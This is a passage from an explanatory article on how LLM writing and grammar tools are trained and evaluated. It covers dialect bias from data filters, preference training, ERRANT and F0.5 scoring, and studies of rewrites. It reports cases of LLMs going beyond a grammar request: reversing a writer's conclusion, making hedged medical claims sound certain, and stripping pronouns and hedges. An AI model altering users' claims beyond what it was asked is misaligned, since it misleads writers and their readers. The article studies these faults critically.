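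In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, where local home values were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

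The filter was no better at finding accurate text, and gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English test for non-native speakers, its scores varied far more with the essay question than with the examiner's mark. School opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower than similar pieces without them. Nobody has traced rewrites that delete "I don't think" back to a filter, though a connection is possible.

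The evidence on dialect is stronger. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how often African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, appeared in 12 collections of training text. It made up as little as 0.007% of documents in those collections, and 0.0009% in another collection filtered strictly for educational content. They then ran 16 filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

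The estimates rely on an automatic classifier that often mislabeled lists of rappers' names as dialect, so the true share could be even lower. Native speakers also judged that about half of the genuine-looking examples in one filtered collection were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Such text gives a model few examples of how speakers of the dialect actually write.

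*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) suggests that autocomplete could steer dialect writers towards standard English. The researchers gave six LLMs the opening of a tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes", and two ways to continue it. Five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across more than 17,000 tweets, all six models leaned towards standard English even when the preceding text was in dialect. This tendency was strongest for grammatical constructions such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

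The researchers reduced the bias without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on dialect text and on standard text, then added some of that difference back while the model ran. This improved the match with the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative, which suggests that the models can continue in dialect but don't by default.

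*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested LLM writing help on several national varieties of English and found that 71.5% of the phrases that convey politeness or respect disappeared. For example, a model might replace an Indian professional's "Kindly revert back" with "Please respond", losing the formality that acknowledged the reader's rank. An instruction to preserve such phrases reduced the losses by 29%. The test used a list of 108 markers, and software and LLMs judged the results, so it can't show how speakers of these varieties would feel about the changes.

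Neither experiment tested a dedicated grammar button or showed that a filter caused the bias. But a corrector trained on learner sentences has an added difficulty, because "he be working" is correct in African American English and looks exactly like a learner's mistake. A developer could extend the method of Staruch and colleagues by adding correct dialect sentences to the training data, each paired with an unchanged copy as its correction. The project on gender-inclusive correction did something similar with pronouns. It created about 63,000 training sentences that use "they" for one person so that the tool would not treat it as an error.

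A Nigerian student applying to an American university may want standard American English, and a tool that accepted every local form wouldn't help her. Writers should be able to choose the variety, but developers make that choice for them when they remove the other varieties from the training text.

### Preference training and favoured words

Preference training can narrow an LLM's style even if the LLM first learned from varied text. Developers train a scoring model on raters' choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to guide the LLM's training.

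Training can amplify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose a crisp sentence over a hesitant one 60% of the time. In the usual method, the difference between the two sentences' scores is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of the crisp version by e^(0.41/β), where β is a setting that controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If both versions were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the fully trained model writes the crisp version about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the hesitant one 40% of the time.

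Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in words such as "delve" and "intricate", which LLMs use far more than people do. They used Meta's Llama to identify words whose overuse might come from preference training. They then imitated the rating process with human participants, who tended to prefer versions of a text that contained such words. This is evidence that preference training contributes to the overuse, although the participants may not judge text as a company's paid raters do.

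*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Mire and colleagues (2025), who found that scoring models also prefer standard English. Xing and colleagues note earlier findings that LLMs used as raters tend to choose longer responses, which would push a rewriter towards padding, though a busy human might prefer concise text.

Raters could protect meaning better if developers showed them the writer's draft and asked which of two versions kept its claims and the doubts the writer expressed, before asking which one read better. For a sentence that was already correct, one of the two versions should always be the original.

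## Counting unnecessary corrections

Researchers usually score a grammar corrector by running it on sentences that a person has already corrected and comparing the two sets of edits. An edit counts as right if the person also made it and wrong otherwise. This works well for finding tools that edit too much but poorly for finding tools that change meaning, because needlessly swapping "big" for "large" lowers the score exactly as much as deleting "not".

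### How ERRANT finds and labels edits

A corrector returns a whole sentence, so the tester first has to work out what it changed. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced ERRANT, the program that most researchers now use for this. ERRANT gives each addition, deletion, replacement and swap a penalty, and aligns the two sentences using the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. Replacing a word with a related one, such as another form of the same verb, carries a smaller penalty than replacing it with an unrelated one. Suppose a learner writes "We took a guide tour on center city" and the correction is "We took a guided tour of the city center". The program pairs "guide" with "guided" and "on" with "of", and can recognise that "center" and "city" have changed places.

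About 50 rules then sort the edits into 25 categories. If the corrected sentence is "He is asleep now", the category depends on what "is" replaced. Replacing "iss" counts as a spelling correction, replacing "are" as subject-verb agreement, replacing "was" as tense, and replacing "has" as a wrong choice of verb. A prefix marks whether each edit adds a missing word, removes an unnecessary one or replaces one. Combining the prefixes and categories gives about 55 labels, according to *METC* (2026). Five researchers checked the labels on 200 edits, and each rated at least 95% of them as good or acceptable.

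The categories describe grammar, so an edit's category is a poor guide to what it does to the meaning. For example, ERRANT puts changing "could" to "should" in the same tense category as changing "eats" to "ate". But if the nurse writes "The hospital could pay night staff more", changing "could" to "should" turns a possibility into a demand.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

The person's corrections are called the reference. A tool's edit matches the reference only if it changes the same words in the same place to the same new words. Precision (P) is again the share of the tool's edits that match, and recall (R) the share of the reference edits that it made. The usual overall score combines them:

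F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Researchers generally describe this as giving precision twice the weight of recall. If M is the number of matching edits, U the number of unmatched edits and N the number of reference edits the tool missed, the score is 1.25M / (1.25M + U + 0.25N). One unmatched edit therefore adds as much to the denominator as four missed corrections.

*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a teacher's reason for caring more about precision: wrong feedback can mislead students about the rules. Every writer also has a reason to care, because a needless edit puts in words she didn't choose, and she may not notice. If the tool misses an error instead, her own words stay on the page, and she or her reader can usually still see what she meant.

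Karpo and Chernodub measured how stricter instructions affect an LLM's corrections. The figures below are for Claude Opus 4.6 on the BEA-2019 development set, which contains 4,384 sentences from essays by learners and native speakers. The plain instruction was to fix all grammar and spelling errors. The stricter one was to make minimal edits, without paraphrasing or changing the style. The last three columns are calculated from the precision and recall, and show what the model did for every 100 corrections in the reference.

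| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Matching edits | Unmatched edits | Missed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.63 | 51.11 | 56.20 | 51 | 38 | 49 |
| Minimal edits | 70.16 | 30.74 | 55.84 | 31 | 13 | 69 |

For the plain instruction, the formula gives 1.25 × 57.63 × 51.11 / (0.25 × 57.63 + 51.11) = 56.20. The stricter instruction halved the number of edits and removed about two thirds of the unmatched ones, but it also lost 20 good corrections, and F0.5 barely changed. Anyone comparing the two on F0.5 alone would think they performed much the same, so a tester should always ask for precision and recall separately.

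Not every unmatched edit is an overcorrection. Some are wrong fixes for real errors, and others are good fixes that differ from the reference.

### Two test sets for minimal edits

For years the standard test was CoNLL-2014, which came from a competition run by the conference of that name. It has only 1,312 sentences, from essays that 25 South-East Asian undergraduates wrote on two topics. Bryant, Felice and colleagues describe a broader replacement in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. Its test set has 4,477 sentences by 334 writers from around the world, on about 50 topics.

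Each sentence in the BEA-2019 test set has five references written by different annotators, and ERRANT scores the tool's output against whichever one gives the best result. CoNLL-2014 has two references per sentence, and the BEA-2019 development set has one. More references give a correction more chances to match one. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.54 on the development set and 75.14 on the test set, and the extra references probably explain much of the gap.

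The score also depends on the scoring program. Researchers usually score CoNLL-2014 with an older program called M2, which can merge two neighbouring unmatched edits and count them as one. When Bryant, Felice and Briscoe rescored the 2014 competition with their own program, the winner's F0.5 fell from 37.33 to 33.39. A score is therefore of little use unless readers know which test set and scoring program produced it.

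### Where LLMs overcorrect

Overcorrection is worst in text with few errors. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested small open models on CWEB-G, a set of website sentences with few errors. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a precision of 19.8% there, meaning that the human corrector had not made about four in five of its edits. On BEA-2019, which has more errors, its precision was 52.3%. A grammar button may therefore make more needless edits per error fixed for a competent writer than for a beginner.

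Some kinds of edit are also much less reliable than others. Labib and colleagues trained GPT-4o on corrected essays and broke down its edits by ERRANT category. Only 7% of its spelling changes were false by this count, but more than half of the adverbs and adjectives it inserted were. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to elaborate. This is worrying because inserting an adverb such as "always", "clearly" or "perhaps" can change what the writer meant.

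### Stricter instructions and longer lists

Developers can reduce overcorrection by training a model on sentences that need no edit, but many companies can't retrain the LLM they use. Karpo and Chernodub tried to reduce it with instructions alone. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, starting from the plain instruction.

Asking for minimal edits raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, while recall fell by 6 to 22 points. Adding eight worked examples recovered some of the lost recall for six of the seven models. Also listing ERRANT's 25 categories, to tell the model which edits were admissible, helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro once the examples were included, and made the other five slightly worse.

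One of the worked examples shows how a "minimal edit" can change the facts. In the original, Alison "went to his parents house by car". The correction adds the apostrophe and changes "his" to "her". The sentence alone doesn't show whether Alison was visiting her own parents or, say, a boyfriend's, though the rest of the essay may have made that clear. A model that imitates this example may guess whose parents a writer means.

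The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the instructions, with occasional human guidance. At each step it looked for the ERRANT category with the most errors, read some of the affected sentences and proposed a single change. It kept the change only if both the overall score and that category's score improved. For Google's smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, this process replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. The new instructions included the warning "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake" and gave "Maybe I will change my mind, maybe not" as an example of a sentence that needed no edit.

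Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test when given instructions developed for a smaller Gemini model. Its precision was 82.29, compared with about 53 under the plain instruction, and it needed no retraining. Some of the gain may come from matching the habits of BEA-2019's annotators, such as where they put commas. On CoNLL-2014, the refined instructions raised the scores of four models and slightly lowered those of the other three.

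Part of the improvement came from batching, or giving the model a numbered list of sentences to correct in one request. The researchers had expected this only to save time and money. But as the list grew from one sentence to 120, the share of sentences that Gemini 3.1 Pro left untouched rose from 34% to 51%. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share rose from 44% to 81%, mostly because the model missed more errors. The larger models got their best F0.5 from lists of about 15 sentences, but the gain was modest. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 59.28 to 60.54 on the development set.

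It is still unclear why batching works. For each word it writes, an LLM calculates how much weight to give each earlier word, and these weights add up to one. Karpo and Chernodub hypothesise that a longer list leaves less weight for each sentence, so the model fixes the obvious errors without polishing the style. They did not check this by examining a model's internals. Another possible explanation is that a numbered list resembles a proofreading exercise.

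Not every model showed this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed slightly more text when given 120 sentences at once than when given one. The lists also consisted of shuffled, unrelated sentences, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs with the sentences of a single email.

### Voting on each edit

Goto and colleagues use a different method, which needs neither retraining nor careful instructions. They reason that there are only a few ways to fix a grammatical error but many ways to polish a sentence, so if a model corrects the same sentence several times, the real corrections should recur more often than the needless ones. The method has four steps:

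1. Ask one model for eight corrections of the same sentence, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Use ERRANT to list the edits in each version.
3. Count how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
4. Apply to the original sentence only the edits that reach a chosen threshold, such as seven out of eight.

In one example, a learner wrote that once "the semester start", students "can not get away from" sunshine, beach and travelling. Llama's ordinary answer corrected "start" to "starts", but it also contracted "can not", changed "travelling" to the American spelling, inserted "the" before "beach" and added irrelevant text at the end. With a threshold of seven, only the correction to "starts" remained.

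The table compares the results of the ordinary answer and the vote for three small models. The researchers chose each threshold on separate development data, and all were between six and eight.

| Test set | Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G | Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| CWEB-G | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
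| CWEB-G | Qwen3-8B | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 | 38.5 → 42.9 |
| BEA-2019 | Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
| BEA-2019 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 | 54.0 → 63.1 |
| BEA-2019 | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |

Voting always raised precision and lowered recall. It also made the results less sensitive to the wording of the instructions. But the model has to write every sentence eight times, and voting lowered scores on a set of German learner texts that needed heavier correction. A sequence tagger, an older kind of tool with only 0.4 billion parameters, still beat all three models, with an F0.5 of 46.9 on CWEB-G and 73.9 on BEA-2019.

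Voting removes edits that a model makes only some of the time, but not those it makes habitually. Suppose a model deletes "perhaps" from a particular sentence 60% of the time, independently in each version. The chance that at least seven of eight versions delete it is about 11%, so the word usually survives. If the model deletes it 95% of the time, the chance is 94%. Preference training can make a model's habits about this strong.

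A low threshold can also combine incompatible edits. If the nurse types "The new policy are unfair", four versions might change "are" to "is" and the other four might change "policy" to "policies". With a threshold of four, both edits pass and the result is "The new policies is unfair". A threshold of seven would reject both edits and leave the original error. That counts as a miss, but it is better for the nurse because the tool has no way to determine whether she meant one policy or several.

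A second model can also undo unnecessary corrections. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) told GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can". On the BEA-2019 test, this gave a recall of 69.4 but a precision of only 51.9. They then trained a smaller model to compare the original with the overcorrected version and restore whatever GPT-3.5 should have left alone. Precision rose to 78.0, and recall fell only slightly, to 67.8. Among these remedies, this one misses the fewest additional errors for each needless edit it removes, but it requires training data and a second model.

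### Good edits that count as wrong

Many edits that don't match a reference are good, because no set of references could include every valid correction. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even a short sentence has more than 1,000 valid corrections on average.

Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 cases in which their trained GPT-4o had corrected something differently from the reference. Two other LLMs judged each case, and human experts decided those on which the two disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the reference in 26%, and rated the two equally valid in 38%. So they rated about three quarters of these supposedly wrong edits at least as good as the human's. But they were comparing corrections, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant.

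Zhan and colleagues try to fix the score by rechecking unmatched edits. Their judge, also called JELV, accepts an edit if it is grammatical, keeps the meaning and makes the sentence more fluent. The full version uses three LLMs in turn and agreed with human experts about 91% of the time. A smaller, cheaper version, which they use for scoring, was right 79% of the time. They then split the edits it rejects into overcorrections and failed attempts to fix real errors, so that a tester can penalise the two differently.

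JELV is a fairer test for a polishing button, but it is too lenient for a grammar button. It can accept a change to a correct sentence if the new version reads better. It also accepts an edit that departs from the original meaning if the edit makes the meaning clearer, so it could accept replacing "not fair, at least not yet" with "unfair".

A simpler way to test a grammar button is to run it on sentences that careful readers have found correct. Any edit is then an overcorrection, so the tester doesn't need a list of acceptable alternatives.

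### Harmful edits that cost almost nothing

Suppose two tools each make 100 edits, of which 82 match the reference. The first tool's other 18 edits replace words with harmless synonyms, while the second tool's other 18 each delete "not" from a sentence. If both tools miss the same number of errors, they have the same precision, recall and F0.5. ERRANT's categories won't reliably distinguish the two tools either, because they record the kind of word that changed, not how the change affected the claim.

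A harmful edit can even count in a tool's favour if the human corrector made it too. In the learner's sentence about the semester, the reference changes "get away from" to "get over". Students who can't get away from the beach are stuck there or don't want to leave, while students who can't get over it are still marvelling at it. The voting method left the learner's phrase alone, and the score counts this as a missed correction.

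The remedy is to read the edits that don't match the reference, starting with those that involve "not", "perhaps", "only", "should" and similar words. If a tool makes 1,000 edits with a precision of 82%, about 180 won't match, and one person could read those in an afternoon. That person should also read a sample of the matching edits, since the reference may be wrong.

### Tests that reward rewriting

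Everything so far assumes that fewer changes are better. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, argued that this produces sentences that are grammatical but awkward. One learner wrote:

> they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it.

Minimal edits to one sentence give "an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which no native speaker would write. A fluency edit gives "such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it". Four fluency rewrites were collected for each of 1,511 sentences from an English exam. They changed 13 characters per sentence on average, about twice as many as the corrections in the collection that supplied CoNLL-2014's training data.

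Testers usually score JFLEG with GLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a tool's sentence shares with the human rewrites. GLEU also penalises a tool for keeping wording that the human editors changed. A tool that leaves a clumsy but correct phrase alone therefore loses points on JFLEG but not on BEA-2019.

The same tool can look good on one test and mediocre on another. Of the four systems that Napoles and colleagues compared, the one that people ranked best on JFLEG came third on CoNLL-2014, and the one that came first on CoNLL-2014 was among the weakest on JFLEG. Goto and colleagues found a similar conflict when they chose vote thresholds. Qwen3-8B did best on BEA-2019 when an edit needed seven votes out of eight, but best on JFLEG when an edit needed only one.

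People who compare corrections often prefer the fluent version. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared ERRANT's ranking of 12 correction systems with human rankings. The agreement was 0.39, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). Adding two sets of fluent rewrites by people lowered it to −0.58, because the judges liked the rewrites and ERRANT penalised them. The paper concludes that edit counting undervalues good rewriting. That is true for a tool meant to polish text, but a grammar checker that rewrites deserves the low score because the user didn't ask for a rewrite.

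Fluency scores can also miss changes in meaning. Napoles and colleagues read 100 outputs from each of their four systems and found that the top-ranked one had changed the meaning of 15 sentences, while the others mostly preserved it. One learner had written "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly". The system returned "First, please let me buy something bad", which is fluent and free of errors. Current LLMs rarely make such absurd changes, but a tester who uses JFLEG to assess a polishing button still needs to check separately that each sentence keeps its writer's meaning.

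## Comparing AI revisions with the revisions people make

A list of acceptable corrections is of little use for testing a tool that rewrites whole sentences, because nearly every word can differ. A tester can instead compare the tool's revision with what the writer would have done with the same draft. If people usually keep their conclusions when they revise and the tool often changes them, the tool is at fault, even if its sentences read well.

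Abdulhai and colleagues based a test on this idea, using 86 essays about self-driving cars from ArgRewrite-v2, a 2021 collection that predates ChatGPT. Each writer had written a first draft, received expert feedback and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to three LLMs (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the results with the human second drafts. They call this a counterfactual analysis because the human revision shows what would have happened without the LLM.

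Each LLM worked under five instructions, with the expert's feedback and without it:

- **General:** revise the essay.
- **Minimal:** rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- **Grammar:** revise the essay for grammar.
- **Completion:** treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- **Expansion:** develop the ideas in more detail and depth.

The name "minimal" is misleading because the instruction tells the model to rewrite the essay and limits only its length. Only the grammar instruction, out of the five, resembles the grammar button in a writing tool.

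### Two ways to measure the change

The researchers first converted each draft into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. To plot the drafts in two dimensions, they used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the essays varied most. Each draft is a point on the plot, and an arrow from the first draft to the second shows how far the revision moved the essay and in which direction.

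The other measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores word order and compares how often each word appears. Suppose a two-word draft reads "policy unfair" and its rewrite reads "policy unjust". The shares of "policy", "unfair" and "unjust" are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the draft and (0.5, 0, 0.5) in the rewrite. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the two sets of shares, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).
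2. For each text, multiply each word's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the average share, and add up the results. "Policy" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. The other word contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5. Both texts therefore score 0.5.
3. Average the two scores, which gives a divergence of 0.5 bits.

The result is 0 if every word makes up the same share of both texts and 1 if the texts have no words in common. It measures differences in vocabulary rather than meaning. Changing "unfair" to "fair" would also score 0.5, although it reverses the claim, and the divergence between "the manager blamed the nurse" and "the nurse blamed the manager" is 0.

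The study's charts label the result a "distance", which often means the square root of the divergence. If it does here, the toy case would score 0.71, so anyone repeating the test should check whether their software reports the divergence or its square root.

### What the LLMs changed

The human revisions mostly moved an essay's embedding by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku moved the embeddings least of the models, averaging 0.476 when told to revise generally with feedback. GPT-5 mini moved them nearly three times as far as the human revisions did, with many essays above 0.7. Claude Haiku's average rose to 0.570 under the "minimal" instruction, which one might expect because that was an instruction to rewrite.

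The LLMs also made the essays less personal. Under the "minimal" instruction, pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%, while human revisers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. On the map, the human revisions appear as short arrows pointing in many directions, and the LLM revisions as longer arrows pointing mostly in the same direction.

Neither measure shows whether an essay still argues the same thing, so it helps to read one. One writer's first draft was against self-driving cars, and the second draft kept its concluding verdict word for word. GPT-5 mini did not:

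| Version | Conclusion about self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Writer, both drafts | They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| GPT-5 mini, "grammar" | For now, they are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" |
| GPT-5 mini, "minimal" | They "present serious trade-offs" and "offer real benefits for certain groups" |

The "grammar" version adds a doubt and a time limit that the writer never expressed, the reverse of what happened to the nurse's sentence. The "minimal" version turns the writer's opposition into a balanced assessment.

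### How much the feedback explains

The study's most alarming claim is that LLMs change the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. But many of the "grammar" runs also gave the model the expert's feedback, which asked for changes to the content, so the model had contradictory instructions. In the essay above, the writer and GPT-5 mini both added a passage about what hackers could do, so both were probably following the same comment.

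The runs without feedback, which are in the appendix, show much smaller changes. With one embedding model, leaving out the feedback cut the shift under the grammar instruction from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. With another, called MiniLM, the shifts without feedback were:

| Instruction, no feedback | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
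| "Minimal" | 0.347 | 0.240 |

A request to fix grammar therefore moved the essays only about a ninth to a fifth as far as a request to rewrite them at the same length. The study is strong evidence that rewriting moves an essay a long way, but much weaker evidence that a grammar request does. Even when the average shift is small, the tool could have deleted a few hedges, so the tester still has to read the edits.

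The human second drafts are also the wrong comparison for a tool that only corrects grammar. The writers added paragraphs, dropped others and sharpened their arguments, and a good grammar tool should change far less than they did.

People's own revisions are a fairer comparison for general revision, where an LLM can go wrong by guessing the writer's position. In a first draft, one writer was "wary of the notion of automatic cars" and listed benefits and risks, but didn't say what society should do. A careful tool would have asked. The writer's second draft argued that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini's general revision gave nearly the opposite answer, concluding "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though its narrator still wouldn't buy such a car.

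Abdulhai and colleagues say the LLM revisions generally moved towards supporting self-driving cars. All 86 essays were on that topic, so the result doesn't show how the models would shift the stance of essays on other topics.

Human revision isn't a perfect standard of quality. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people edited scientific abstracts. The editors improved the weakest passages and tended to make the strongest ones worse. LLM editors likewise raised the weakest abstracts to about average and lowered the scores of the best. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise. The human draft is still useful for comparison because it shows what the writer wanted to argue, even if it isn't the best possible essay.

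### What happened when people chose how to use an LLM

Real users can reject a bad rewrite, but the essay test doesn't give the writer that choice. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without an LLM, and 55 could use one as they liked.

Many of the 55 writers barely used the AI. The researchers divided the writers into heavy users, who had it write much of the essay, and light users, who ignored it or mainly asked for information or advice. An LLM then classified each essay as for the proposition, against it or neutral.

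The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy LLM users than among people without an LLM. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without an LLM had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without an LLM, and they didn't find the writing significantly easier. The light users' essays and ratings resembled those of the people without an LLM.

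People chose whether to be heavy users, which weakens the comparison. Someone who has no strong opinion about money, or who is in a hurry, may be more likely both to hand the essay to the LLM and to end up with a neutral one. The researchers sorted people before analysing the results, which prevents one kind of bias, but they used the finished essays to help sort them. An essay that sounded like an LLM could therefore have helped put its writer in the heavy group, which makes it less surprising that this group's essays sounded that way.

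A safer analysis would compare all 55 people who had access to an LLM with all 45 who didn't, because participants did not choose whether they had access. Judging by the study's statistics, about 26 of the 55 were heavy users. If the other 29 wrote neutral essays as often as the people without an LLM did, the rise in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 33%, which a study of this size could easily miss. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, an earlier version of the study with 50 users, reported similar complaints about voice and creativity, but it isn't an independent replication.

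Heavy users also often had the LLM generate text rather than edit it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human writing with about 40,000 generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones on 14 measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The measures usually separated generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy, but were much worse at separating edited text from human text. Results for people who let an LLM write their essay may therefore not apply to people who ask it to tidy a paragraph.

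The same caution applies to the third part of the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, an analysis of reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as LLM-generated. The LLM reviews mentioned clarity less often and reproducibility and scalability more often. Their average score was 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews, a difference of 0.3 points or about 7%. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, and its project page gives it as 10%. The analysis suggests that generated reviews use different criteria from human ones. But it can't show that an LLM changed the reviewers' opinions, because nobody knows what they would have written without one.

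### Does a large distance mean a changed meaning?

Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so rewriting a chatty essay in formal prose can move it far on the map even if its meaning stays the same. The map adds another problem because its two axes are the directions in which the drafts differ most. If the clearest difference is that the LLM versions are more formal, one axis may mostly measure formality.

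Researchers have used the same embedding model, MiniLM, to reach opposite conclusions. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had LLMs rewrite 300 personal stories and used MiniLM to check that they had kept the content. The average similarity between an original and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this to confirm that the rewrites changed mainly style. Abdulhai and colleagues took movement in MiniLM's embeddings as evidence of changed meaning. A similarity of 0.85 shows that a rewrite is still about the same events, but not whether it makes the same claims about them.

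Other automatic measures have similar faults. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shared wording can distort measures of semantic similarity. *MindCopilot* (2026) points out that edit distance, which counts changed characters, scores the correction of a wrong name the same as a trivial change of the same length.

Before relying on these measures, a tester can calibrate them on two sets of rewrites, one that changes the style but keeps every claim and one that changes a single claim but keeps the style. If a measure shows a larger change in the first set than in the second, it is mostly detecting style.

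To measure voice separately, the tester can compare the rewrite with other texts the person wrote without help. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) made this comparison for people who edited LLM text to sound more like themselves. The edits that brought the text closer to a person's own style often made it less grammatical by conventional standards. A tool that corrects a writer's unconventional grammar may therefore remove part of what makes the writing recognisable.

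### Asking an LLM to check the meaning

Another option is to give an LLM both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. This can catch a deleted "perhaps" that an embedding would miss, but Kaliutau (2026) found a serious weakness in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. He made one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four LLMs whether the altered passage still meant the same. He then had one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, reword everything except the altered sentence, and asked all four again.

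The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. In the last column, the judge also had a short checklist of things to compare, including qualifications, negation, frequency and causal claims.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
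| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A judge that catches a changed word in an otherwise identical passage may therefore miss it in a full rewrite, where users most need the check. In one case, DeepSeek approved a passage despite identifying a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same passage when given the checklist.

Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found that the rewording may have introduced another shift in 20 of them, which makes the judges' approvals look even worse. He did not test the checklist on full rewrites that kept the meaning, so it may reject good ones. But running it takes almost no resources, so a tester could run it first and then read the passages it rejects.

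Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked whether the rewrite sounds more or less certain than the original, a narrower question that is easier to check. They used GPT-5.4 mini as a judge to compare each pair of texts in both orders, without being told which was the original. When 129 people rated some of the same pairs, they often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgments were closer to their average rating than a typical person's were.

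Five LLMs paraphrased sentences reporting scientific findings, and the judge found a change in certainty in 37.5% to 64% of them. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and a model rewrote it to say that lung disease was the explanation. Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more sentences, which matters to writers who press "improve" several times on the same paragraph. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

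This seems to contradict the essay study, in which LLMs often made opinions more neutral, but the texts were very different. Scientists and radiologists hedge carefully, while people writing opinion essays often don't. The models may be moving both kinds of text towards the same confident but balanced tone, although neither study tested that.

Belem and colleagues did not have people paraphrase the same sentences, so their results can't show whether LLMs are worse than human editors. They cite earlier research suggesting that around 30% of scientific findings sound more certain when journalists and others report them.

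### Do stronger models do better?

The three LLMs in the essay study were small and cheap even when the study came out. Van Nuenen's study is the closest test of stronger models. It used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He gave each model the 300 stories with three requests: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

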